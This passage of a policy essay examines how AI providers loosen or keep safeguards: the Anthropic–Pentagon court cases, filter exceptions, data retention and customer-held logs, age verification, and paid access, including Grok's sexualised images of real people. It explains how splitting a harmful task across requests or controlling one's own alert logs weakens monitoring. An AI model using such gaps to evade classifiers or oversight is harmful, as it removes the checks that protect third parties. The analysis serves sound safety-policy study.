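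Lin thought the security argument was a pretext. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company cannot access models once they are on the department's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close". Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

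On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

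Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority emphasised how unpredictable AI models are. Every supplier's models are unpredictable, but Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the department didn't trust it.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The appeals court let the department keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin ruled against the wider campaign, including the order to civilian agencies and the boycott by contractors. The courts' views on the Constitution are harder to reconcile.

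On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

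### Modified filters for business customers

A business usually wants an exception for a more ordinary reason. Suppose a company builds software that sorts reports of violent abuse for a charity. The reports are full of language that triggers content filters, which block much of the company's legitimate work.

On Azure, the company could ask Microsoft to modify the filters, which Microsoft now calls "guardrails". To apply, it must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program, and meet further requirements. Microsoft's *Limited Access*, an earlier guide, told applicants to select their intended use and apply from an organisation's email address. It said a response would take 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer.

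Microsoft can reject an application to modify its content filters even when the filters cause real trouble. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, nonplasmic (2025) complained that the filters were too strict and had caused "constant problems". The user had asked Microsoft to remove them completely. The post doesn't describe the user's work, so it's unclear whether the rejection was reasonable.

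Microsoft's process combines bought and earned access. The intended use is evidence about the customer, and approval isn't automatic. But account teams generally serve larger customers, so a small company with an equally good reason may not be able to apply. Having an account manager is also weak evidence of whether someone will misuse a model.

Approval wouldn't remove every refusal either, because the model's trained refusals stay in place. The company's abuse reports might now reach the model, but it might still decline to summarise some of them.

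Modified abuse monitoring is a separate exception with its own form. It can remove the human review that Microsoft otherwise uses to investigate suspected abuse. A hospital might want this because its prompts contain patients' records. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* says detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Microsoft still notifies customers about suspected abuse and warns that their service could be interrupted if they don't respond. The criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models.

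A customer could therefore have strict filters and little monitoring, or loose filters and full monitoring. Loosening both is riskier than loosening either alone, because more harmful requests would get through and fewer people could notice them.

### Zero data retention

A law firm that uses an AI model to review a client's documents must keep them confidential. If the provider stores the prompts, its employees might read them, a hacker might steal them, or a court might order the provider to hand them over. Zero data retention avoids most of these risks because the provider doesn't keep the text.

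Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, a guide for users of its coding tool, explains that the standard Enterprise plan doesn't include the feature. A company has to contact Anthropic, which enables it only for qualified accounts. It isn't available on the Free, Pro or Max plans, so this kind of confidentiality is a benefit for business customers.

Even with this term, Anthropic can keep inputs and outputs where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. It might know that an account triggered a classifier 12 times last month without having the 12 conversations. The count is enough to notice a problem, but without the conversations Anthropic would find it difficult to tell a criminal from a novelist, or to prove later what anyone asked for.

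Zero data retention doesn't change the refusal threshold, because the classifiers still check each request as it arrives. But it makes requests harder to connect over time. Suppose an attacker splits a harmful task into 20 requests, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to send each one. With the earlier starting odds of 1 to 9,999, a single request raises the odds of malice only to 1 to 6,666, which is too low to act on. If the 20 requests are independent evidence, together they multiply the starting odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. That raises the odds to roughly 1 to 3, which is easily enough to justify a closer look.

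A system that discards each request after judging it can only assess requests one at a time. Retained classifier results help only if they include weak signals as well as outright flags. Without the text, the provider also can't recheck old requests when it learns about a new kind of attack.

Trusted-access programs make this problem worse, because they let more dual-use requests through on the understanding that someone can hold the user accountable.

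Even so, Anthropic offers eligible customers in its cyber program a temporary exception to 30-day retention on Mythos 5.2, but doesn't offer it to biologists. The difference is defensible if Anthropic thinks misuse in biology could do more harm. The cyber program also requires strong protection against account theft, one of the dangers that stored records help detect.

### Can customers keep the records themselves?

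Anthropic's June rule on 30-day retention caused trouble for companies that had relied on zero data retention, especially in regulated industries. In September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the records but lets the customer hold them.

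The system works as follows:

1. The company uses the model as usual, and the real-time safeguards stay the same.
2. Records of its activity go into the company's own cloud storage, where it can control the encryption keys and decide who has access.
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords or keys.
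4. If they find something, they send a flag to the company, whose own staff investigate. No one at Anthropic has to read the records.

Customers can choose whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of these, though the cloud provider bills for storage. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until it was ready. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

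How well this preserves accountability depends on who is misusing the model. If a criminal steals a bank employee's password and uses the bank's account to write attack code, the bank wants to stop it as much as Anthropic does. Its staff can also check whether that employee was at work that day. The same is mostly true of a rogue employee who doesn't control the alerts.

It works less well if the company itself is the problem. A front company set up to attack others would receive the warnings about its own behaviour, and might also be able to delete the records or withdraw the encryption keys. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer ignores a serious flag. Sending repeated or very serious flags to Anthropic as well, without the underlying text, would partly address this while keeping most of the confidentiality.

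An honest company may also lack the staff to respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has a security team for this, but a small firm might leave an alert unread over a weekend.

Claude Gov and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both leave the records with the customer. Under Claude Gov, Anthropic had no way to analyse them and the monitor couldn't block anything. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps the real-time blocks and lets Anthropic's software look for patterns in the records. That is a reasonable trade-off for a customer with ordinary safeguards. It is harder to justify for a vetted customer whose blocks Anthropic has already loosened, because Anthropic then depends more on records that the customer controls.

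## Should proof of age unlock adult content?

Security professionals and biologists get looser safeguards by showing that they are unlikely to misuse the model. People who prove they are over 18 show only that they are old enough to decide for themselves what to read, not that they are honest, skilled or careful.

Proof of age is enough for some requests because of who bears the risk. In the earlier decision rule, *H* was the harm from helping a malicious person, who would usually hurt somebody else. If a chatbot writes a sex scene for a reader who asked for one, any harm falls mostly on the reader. Most societies let adults but not children take risks like this, as they do with alcohol. This is why proof of age rarely comes with duties. A vetted penetration tester has to agree not to attack strangers, but a reader of erotica has little to promise beyond keeping it away from children.

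This reasoning fails when the content depicts a real person. xAI's chatbot Grok drew global condemnation after people used it to make fake sexual images of real people, including children, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). xAI responded in part by limiting some image tools to paying users, but neither a user's age nor a subscription has any bearing on whether the person in the picture agreed to it. Sexual images of real people without their consent, and any sexual content involving minors, should therefore be prohibited for all users.

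### What the main providers allow

OpenAI had the idea of an adult mode well before it promised one. The Decoder reported on plans for a "grown-up mode" in an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behavior. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults".

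OpenAI planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. By March the plan covered only text. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography. Later that month OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems with the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw little profit in it compared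 with the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI's age checks also made too many mistakes.

OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts, had unanimously warned against the feature. Its members expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and they thought minors would almost certainly get access. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

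Age already changes what ChatGPT refuses. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a more restricted version in August for anyone who says they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software judges to be under 18. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Adults whom OpenAI puts in the teen version by mistake can prove their age to get the ordinary version back, but that version doesn't offer erotica either.

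Sorting users by age protects teenagers only if the teen version works. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens and found that some of the promised guardrails didn't work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported the findings in October in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025, and a "spicy" setting for sexualised images and video a few weeks later. At launch, the setting asked users for their age but not for proof of it. This was a weaker check than the one OpenAI considered inadequate for text, even though sexualised images and video are more dangerous and can depict real people.

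In November 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, stopped under-18s from having any open-ended conversations and offered them more structured activities such as interactive stories. At the time, the company was fighting a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character formed a sexually abusive relationship with him and pushed him to kill himself.

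Anthropic bans sexually explicit material for all users, including adults. The ban covers depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, and erotic chats. This avoids the need to tell adults from minors, but an adult novelist gets the same refusal as a child.

### Three ways to check someone's age

**Self-declaration** means asking users for their date of birth. It costs almost nothing and reveals little about them, but anyone can lie. Research published in 2022 by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over. The share would probably be higher among children trying to reach adult content.

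**Age estimation** infers age from behaviour or from a face. ChatGPT uses behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. Its estimate can override the birth date the user gave at sign-up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that when the estimate is uncertain, the software is supposed to choose the teen version.

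OpenAI hasn't published error rates for this system. Engadget, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that at one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Next Web reports an overall error rate of about 10% in internal tests. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

The evidence on estimating age from faces is much better. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by the US standards institute NIST of age-estimation software on millions of official photographs. In the August 2025 update, the programs' average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photographs taken in immigration offices. These errors are too large to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so services often add a margin. Under the "Challenge 25" rule,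 the software accepts only people who look at least 25 and sends everyone else to another check, such as an ID check.

The table shows how four of the programs performed under this rule. The figures are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Software developer | 14-year-olds accepted | 17-year-olds accepted | 18-year-olds sent to another check | 20-year-olds sent to another check |
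|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (second version) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 97.0% | 89.8% |
| Yoti (third version) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Unissey | 4.7% | 19.1% | 74.8% | 57.6% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 28.3% |

Idemia's program lets through very few minors but turns away nearly every 18-year-old. Hangzhuo AIlu's is more convenient for young adults but accepts more than half of 17-year-olds. A law or policy that requires only "facial age estimation" could therefore have very different results depending on the program used.

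The errors also vary between groups. Yoti's program accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17. One of Innovatrics' programs accepted about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, but almost no 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe. The software is improving, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps are narrowing among the newest programs. But NIST doesn't test whether people can fool the software with make-up or a disguise, so the error rate for teenagers who try this could be higher.

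**A document check** reads the date of birth from an official ID and usually compares the photo with a live selfie. It can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. Errors come from forged and borrowed documents, failed photo matches, and adults who have no suitable ID. It is hard to give a single error rate because the rate depends on how many people cheat and how hard they try.

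### What a 12% error rate means for ChatGPT

Engadget reports that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week. Suppose all of them are under 18, another 700 million users are adults, and the software misjudges 12% of the minors and 10% of the adults. The 700 million is an assumed round number, and the 10% is The Next Web's overall error rate, applied here to adults.

| | Total | Judged to be adults | Judged to be under 18 |
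|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 100 million | 12 million | 88 million |
| Adults | 700 million | 630 million | 70 million |

If adult mode opened automatically for everyone the software classified as an adult, 12 million minors could use it, though fewer would read erotica because not all of them would want to. The software would also lock out 70 million adults until they proved their age, and they would make up about 44% of accounts in the teen version.

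OpenAI could move the software's threshold so that fewer minors pass as adults, but more adults would get the teen version. Safety classifiers involve the same trade-off.

Requiring everyone who wants erotica to also pass a face check as accurate as Idemia's would help much more. Even if all 12 million misjudged minors tried, and all were 17, only about 230,000 would get through. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, which may be optimistic. But almost every 18-year-old would then need to show an ID.

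Predicting age from behaviour is better suited to adding protections than to removing them. A system that misses 12% of minors still leaves the other 88% better protected when it adds a safeguard they would otherwise lack. But if it is the only thing keeping minors out of a new erotic mode, the 12% it misses gain access to content that was previously blocked.

### The privacy cost

The people who most need to prove their age are often adults the software has mistaken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, including one who said they would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie.

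OpenAI sends these users to Persona, the company that also checks IDs for its cyber program. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfies and IDs within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. In January, OpenAI promised adults mistaken for minors a fast and simple way to confirm their age at any time. By late November, OpenAI wrote on its help page that the availability of age verification varied by account, but that adults moved into the teen version after an updated prediction could still verify at any time.

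A service that misjudges users' ages may collect IDs to correct its mistakes, and those IDs can be stolen. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced that hackers had gained access to customer-support data through a contractor, and that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. Many had sent in their IDs to appeal a decision about their age.

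Quick deletion limits the damage but doesn't remove the danger. If half of the 70 million misjudged adults in the ChatGPT example verified at a steady rate over a year, Persona would hold selfies or IDs from about 670,000 of them at any moment, even with seven-day deletion.

Users who refuse to show an ID also give up some privacy, because OpenAI keeps analysing their behaviour to estimate their age. The analysis stops once they verify their age, so they have to choose between showing a document once and being profiled for as long as they use the service.

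A better design separates the organisation that knows who someone is from the one that needs to know their age:

1. A government office or bank that has already checked the person's birth date puts a signed digital credential on their phone.
2. The AI company asks the phone whether the user is over 18.
3. The phone sends back a proof, and the company checks that it comes from a trusted issuer. The company doesn't learn the user's name or birth date.

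Two companies that received the same credential could still compare records and work out that they had the same user. Single-use credentials prevent that. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone can show mathematically that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18 without revealing the credential, so even the issuer can't recognise it later. The European Commission published a blueprint for an age-checking app in July 2025 and planned to add zero-knowledge proofs.

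No such system can stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's unlocked phone. An adult could also complete age checks for strangers, and strong anonymity would make that harder to notice. But anonymity is much less of a problem for adult content than for hacking tools, because the company only needs to know that the user is an adult. If it lets someone write exploits, it needs a name so that it can trace an attack.

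### What the law requires

Since July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation and photo ID if the provider implements them well, but not self-declaration. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act as passed in 2023 exempts text-only pornography from these checks. OpenAI's planned mode might therefore have been exempt, but a tool for making explicit images would not be.

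In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The law applies to commercial websites when more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a constitutional right to see much of this material, but the majority held that the law burdens that right only incidentally and that the state's interest in protecting children justifies the burden. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the court should have made Texas show that no less restrictive law would work as well.

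The ruling allows states to require age checks on pornographic sites. It gives little guidance on general-purpose chatbots, which probably fall well below the one-third limit even with an adult mode.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI. They must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue.

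SB 243 doesn't require companies to check anyone's age, and its rules for minors depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor. A company that never asks might therefore have fewer duties than one that tries to find out, which is a poor incentive. None of these laws requires an AI company to offer erotica to adults.

### Adult choice and its limits

The argument for an adult mode is strongest for written fiction. Adults can buy explicit novels in bookshops, and a writer may want help with a similar scene. A broad ban also blocks people with no interest in erotica for its own sake, such as a novelist writing about an affair. *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, accuses the company of "sterilizing art" and asks for an age-verified mode instead.

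The Next Web notes that smaller and less scrutinised companies already serve the market for AI-generated adult content. Adults therefore lose less when OpenAI or Anthropic refuses, so neither company has a strong obligation to offer this content. But a refusal may send the user to a service with weaker protections against illegal content or self-harm.

If a teenager gets past an age check and reads an explicit story, the extra harm is probably small, because similar stories are easy to find online. A chatbot that flirts with the same teenager every night is harder to find elsewhere and could do more damage.

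That difference matters for adults too. Critics quoted by Fortune worried about what happens to people's relationships when a chatbot that already tends to flatter users offers sexual conversation 24 hours a day. An age check doesn't address this, because a lonely 40-year-old will pass it. The argument from autonomy assumes that people can weigh the risk and stop when they want to, which is easier to believe about a short story than about a companion that remembers the user and says it loves them.

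The evidence on dependence is still indirect. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Those deaths are a good reason to worry about attachment to chatbots in general, but they happened without an official erotic mode, so they can't show how much sexual content would add to it. The unanimous warning from OpenAI's advisers is also indirect evidence, because it was a prediction.

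A provider could act on this difference by allowing explicit fiction for verified adults while keeping its limits on romantic companions. The boundary would be hard to enforce, because a long roleplay can start as a story and turn into a relationship. But this policy would give writers most of what they are asking for and keep restrictions where the advisers are most concerned.

Adults would still have to give up some anonymity. A record that links a name to someone's sexual interests can be dangerous, for example in a country where homosexuality is a crime. A provider that offers an adult mode should therefore accept proofs of age that don't reveal identity, and should store as little as possible about who has used it. An adult who prefers not to verify should lose only the explicit material. Under OpenAI's current system, an adult whom the software mistakes for a minor also loses violent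 roleplay and other content unrelated to erotica.

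## Does paying ever justify a looser safeguard?

Most access programs require customers to have a paid account before anyone reviews their evidence, but paying doesn't by itself loosen a safeguard. xAI came closer to selling looser safeguards in January 2026, when it responded to an outcry over sexualised images of real people by limiting Grok's image tools to paying users.

### Where money enters the cyber programs

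Anthropic charges no fee for its Cyber Verification Program but doesn't open it to people on the Free plan. An individual needs a subscription such as Pro, or an API account with billing set up. Red Team Access and Specialized Access require an Enterprise plan or the API, so a company with only a Team subscription can't get either.

This is less of a wealth test than it seems, because a company can open an API account, buy some credits and pay for what it uses. A small testing firm can therefore apply for the same tier as a bank. Leaving out Team plans also makes practical sense, because their administrators can't give looser safeguards to only some staff, which would make the 75-seat limit on Red Team Access hard to enforce. Anthropic doesn't give this reason, but it fits the rules.

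Excluding the Free plan is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a free user could show the same passport and describe the same work. Anthropic may want a payment record, or may not want reviewers to work on applications from people who bring in no revenue. The second is an understandable business reason, but it is unrelated to risk.

OpenAI's rule for individuals is stricter. Applicants can't start the identity check until they have an eligible paid plan and have secured their account. If the plan later stops qualifying, OpenAI can withdraw its approval. Fixing the plan doesn't automatically restore access, and OpenAI reviews any new application and may reject it.

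An approved bug hunter who cancels their subscription after a bad month may lose the looser safeguards, even though they have the same name, record and hardware key as before and are no more likely to attack anyone. The hardware key also costs money, but that expense is easier to defend because the key makes the account harder to steal.

### Discounts, credits and grants

Anthropic also makes its models cheaper for some people who would struggle to pay. In August 2026, it offered scientists 10,000 seats for a year. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a standard seat is free instead of $20 a month, and a premium seat with five times the usage costs $15 a month instead of $100. A laboratory with 25 premium seats would save $25,500 over the year.

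The head of a research group at an accredited university or nonprofit institute has to apply and prove their affiliation. Companies pay the standard price. Anthropic's terms for the offer require a valid payment method even for the free seats.

A discount doesn't change the refusal threshold. When the discount offer began, a virologist with a free seat got the same refusals as one who paid full price.

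Researchers who need more usage than their seats allow can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. A related scheme comes closer to combining financial help with looser safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) invited applications for research on rare genetic diseases, offering up to $50,000 in credits over six months, and projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might also be eligible for exemptions. A small nonprofit could therefore get credits and a looser threshold because of the research it planned to do.

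Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs and can't afford heavy AI use. Anthropic had already donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The new fund is starting with a few large grants, so an individual maintainer may benefit only indirectly, when a recipient repairs their project. Unlike cash, the credits can be spent only on Claude.

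### The Grok paywall

Users can ask Grok to edit photos through its public account on X, the social network that xAI owned. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or pose them sexually. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition that covered swimwear and men, and estimated just over 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children extrapolates from 101 images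 in a random sample of 20,000, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Late on 8 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, and gave them a link to subscribe. According to DW, xAI did this to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers have a card on file, which in theory would make them easier for investigators to identify.

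The British prime minister's office called the paywall "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The office also said it was "not a solution", according to SpaceDaily. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, called it "a money grab" and said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* described the paywall as an attempt to make money from sexual abuse imagery. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend.

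The paywall also had gaps. A week later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still change images on X by clicking an edit button. They could also still use Grok's separate app and website.

On 14 January, X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. In places where it is illegal to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear, X also blocked users from doing so. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban on edits didn't cover the Grok app or website, where people could make sexual content in private. By March xAI had put image generation there behind a paywall too, but in June people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

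The effect of the first paywall is hard to determine. Conger and colleagues say it significantly reduced the number of images. But *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had added safeguards. The paywall alone could explain the fall only if paying users had already been requesting such images at less than a fifth of the average rate. St. Clair's experience makes that doubtful, so filters that applied to everyone probably caused much of the fall.

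xAI could have started with such filters. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected requests that people had sent to Grok. CIR's *Grok’d* reports that more than half used similar or repeated wording that served no purpose beyond undressing and degrading people. CIR argues that a platform could easily detect these prompts and block them without much effect on other users.

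Ofcom and the European Commission are still investigating the case. Ofcom began in January and in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it already has.

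### Does payment show that someone is safer?

**A card payment can lead investigators to a person**, because the bank has usually checked who its customer is. But criminals use stolen cards, and Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan how easy it is to give false details and use temporary payment methods. Even with a genuine card, the AI company learns mainly that a payment went through, and the bank may not identify the customer without a legal order.

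The European Commission had already objected to X treating payment as proof of identity. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies the following July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

The need to trace users also doesn't justify charging them. A provider that wants a traceable card can require one without charging it. Anthropic's free seats for scientists, for example, require a payment method. A provider that wants a verified name can check a passport.

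**A price partly discourages mass abuse.** Many people who would make a cruel picture as a joke won't pay $8 for it, the monthly price of St. Clair's subscription to X. But a flat fee hardly affects heavy users, because someone who makes 1,000 images in a month pays less than a cent for each. The fee matters more if the provider closes abusive accounts quickly. If each account lasts for only 50 images, the cost rises to 16 cents an image, and the abuser has to keep finding new cards.

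Price deters serious attackers much less effectively. A criminal gang that expects to make $100,000 from a working exploit won't be deterred by a $200 subscription, but a student who wants to test a free program might be. As the earlier worked example showed, a paid plan could even be a sign of higher risk if criminals are more willing to pay than ordinary users.

Willingness to pay is also weak evidence of how much good someone will do. A volunteer who repairs a program used by millions of people may earn nothing from it. In the decision rule, *B* includes the benefit to all those people, which the volunteer's budget doesn't reflect.

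A refundable deposit would deter misuse better than a fee, because users would lose the money only if the provider caught them misusing the model. With a $10,000 deposit and a 10% chance of getting caught, an attacker would face an expected loss of $1,000. But many honest people couldn't spare $10,000, so an employer or a nonprofit would have to put it up for them. A deposit would also do little to stop someone trying to build a biological weapon.

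Review costs money because someone has to read applications, check certificates and watch the accounts afterwards. It is reasonable to ask applicants to share that cost, but a fee for review is different from a fee for permission. A learner driver, for example, pays for the driving test whether or not they pass, so the examiner gains nothing by passing a bad driver.

A subscription gives the provider some reason to be lenient, because it keeps earning money if it approves the customer and the customer stays. A separate review fee, charged whatever the decision, would avoid this. The fee should also reflect the cost of the review. Wybitul estimated that a basic identity check costs under $2, while a $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Reviewing a red team takes far more work, and monitoring is a continuing expense, so those fees could be higher. The provider could waive fees for people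 who can't pay.

### Three arguments about what money should buy

Philosophers have asked more generally whether some things should not be for sale even when buyer and seller agree.

Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), argues that different goods should follow different rules. Money is a fair way to distribute cars and concert tickets, but it shouldn't buy votes, verdicts or public offices. Walzer calls these "blocked exchanges". One example is exemption from military service. A US law of 1863 let men drafted into the Civil War pay $300 to avoid serving, which allowed the rich to escape a dangerous duty that the whole country was supposed to share. Another is professional standing, such as the right to practise as a doctor, which nobody should be able to buy because the public needs to be sure that doctors are qualified.

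Permission to use an AI model for writing exploits is similar to a professional licence. The holder's mistakes and misuse affect other people, so they have good reason to care about the holder's qualifications. Walzer's argument would still allow charging for the model itself, just as it allows a surgeon to buy a scalpel. How far the argument extends is less certain, because it relies on a community's shared understanding of a good, and people have only recently begun to argue about what kind of good AI access is.

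Michael Sandel makes two objections in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). The fairness objection is that people don't choose freely or equally in a market when some are much poorer than others. The corruption objection is that putting a price on something can damage its value or the norms around it. This objection would remain even if everyone had the same amount of money.

Sandel's best-known evidence for the second objection comes from an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting.

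The two objections apply to different cases. Excluding free users from a cyber program is mainly unfair, and giving a poor but qualified bug hunter a free subscription would fix that. Free access would not have fixed the Grok paywall, because an image that undresses a stranger wrongs that person whether or not the user pays. Replying to such a request with a link to subscribe treated payment as the only obstacle.

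Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), identifies four features that make a market "noxious": people so desperate that they will accept almost any terms, people who lack the knowledge or power to protect their own interests, extreme harm to individuals, and extreme harm to society. Her concern about power also covers people who have no part in a deal that affects them, such as children whose parents send them out to work.

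When a provider sells a looser safeguard, the extra risk falls on people such as the woman in an altered photo, or the patients of a hospital whose computers a criminal shuts down with an AI-written exploit. They never agreed to the sale and get nothing from it. Satz thinks regulation sometimes works better than a ban on a noxious market. Real vetting is one form of regulation and could make paid access to a hacking model acceptable, but the Grok paywall did nothing to protect the woman in the photo.

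### Could the sales pay for wider access?

A defender of markets could reply to these objections that if companies willingly pay more for fewer refusals, the provider can spend the extra revenue on better classifiers, faster reviews and free seats for scientists. On this view, forbidding the sale would leave everyone worse off, including the people who can't pay.

This is a good argument for charging companies more for speed, support or higher usage limits, because those rarely put anyone else at risk. It is a weaker argument for loosening safeguards. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, helping strangers did about twice as much expected harm as good.

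Suppose the provider sells those answers, and honest and dishonest users are equally likely to pay. An honest buyer will pay at most what the answer is worth to them. If they pay that much, their whole benefit goes to the provider. Each dollar of revenue would then have to do at least $2 worth of good elsewhere for the sale to be worthwhile overall. The provider could achieve that by spending the money very well, but it could spend revenue from selling faster service just as well, without adding the risk.

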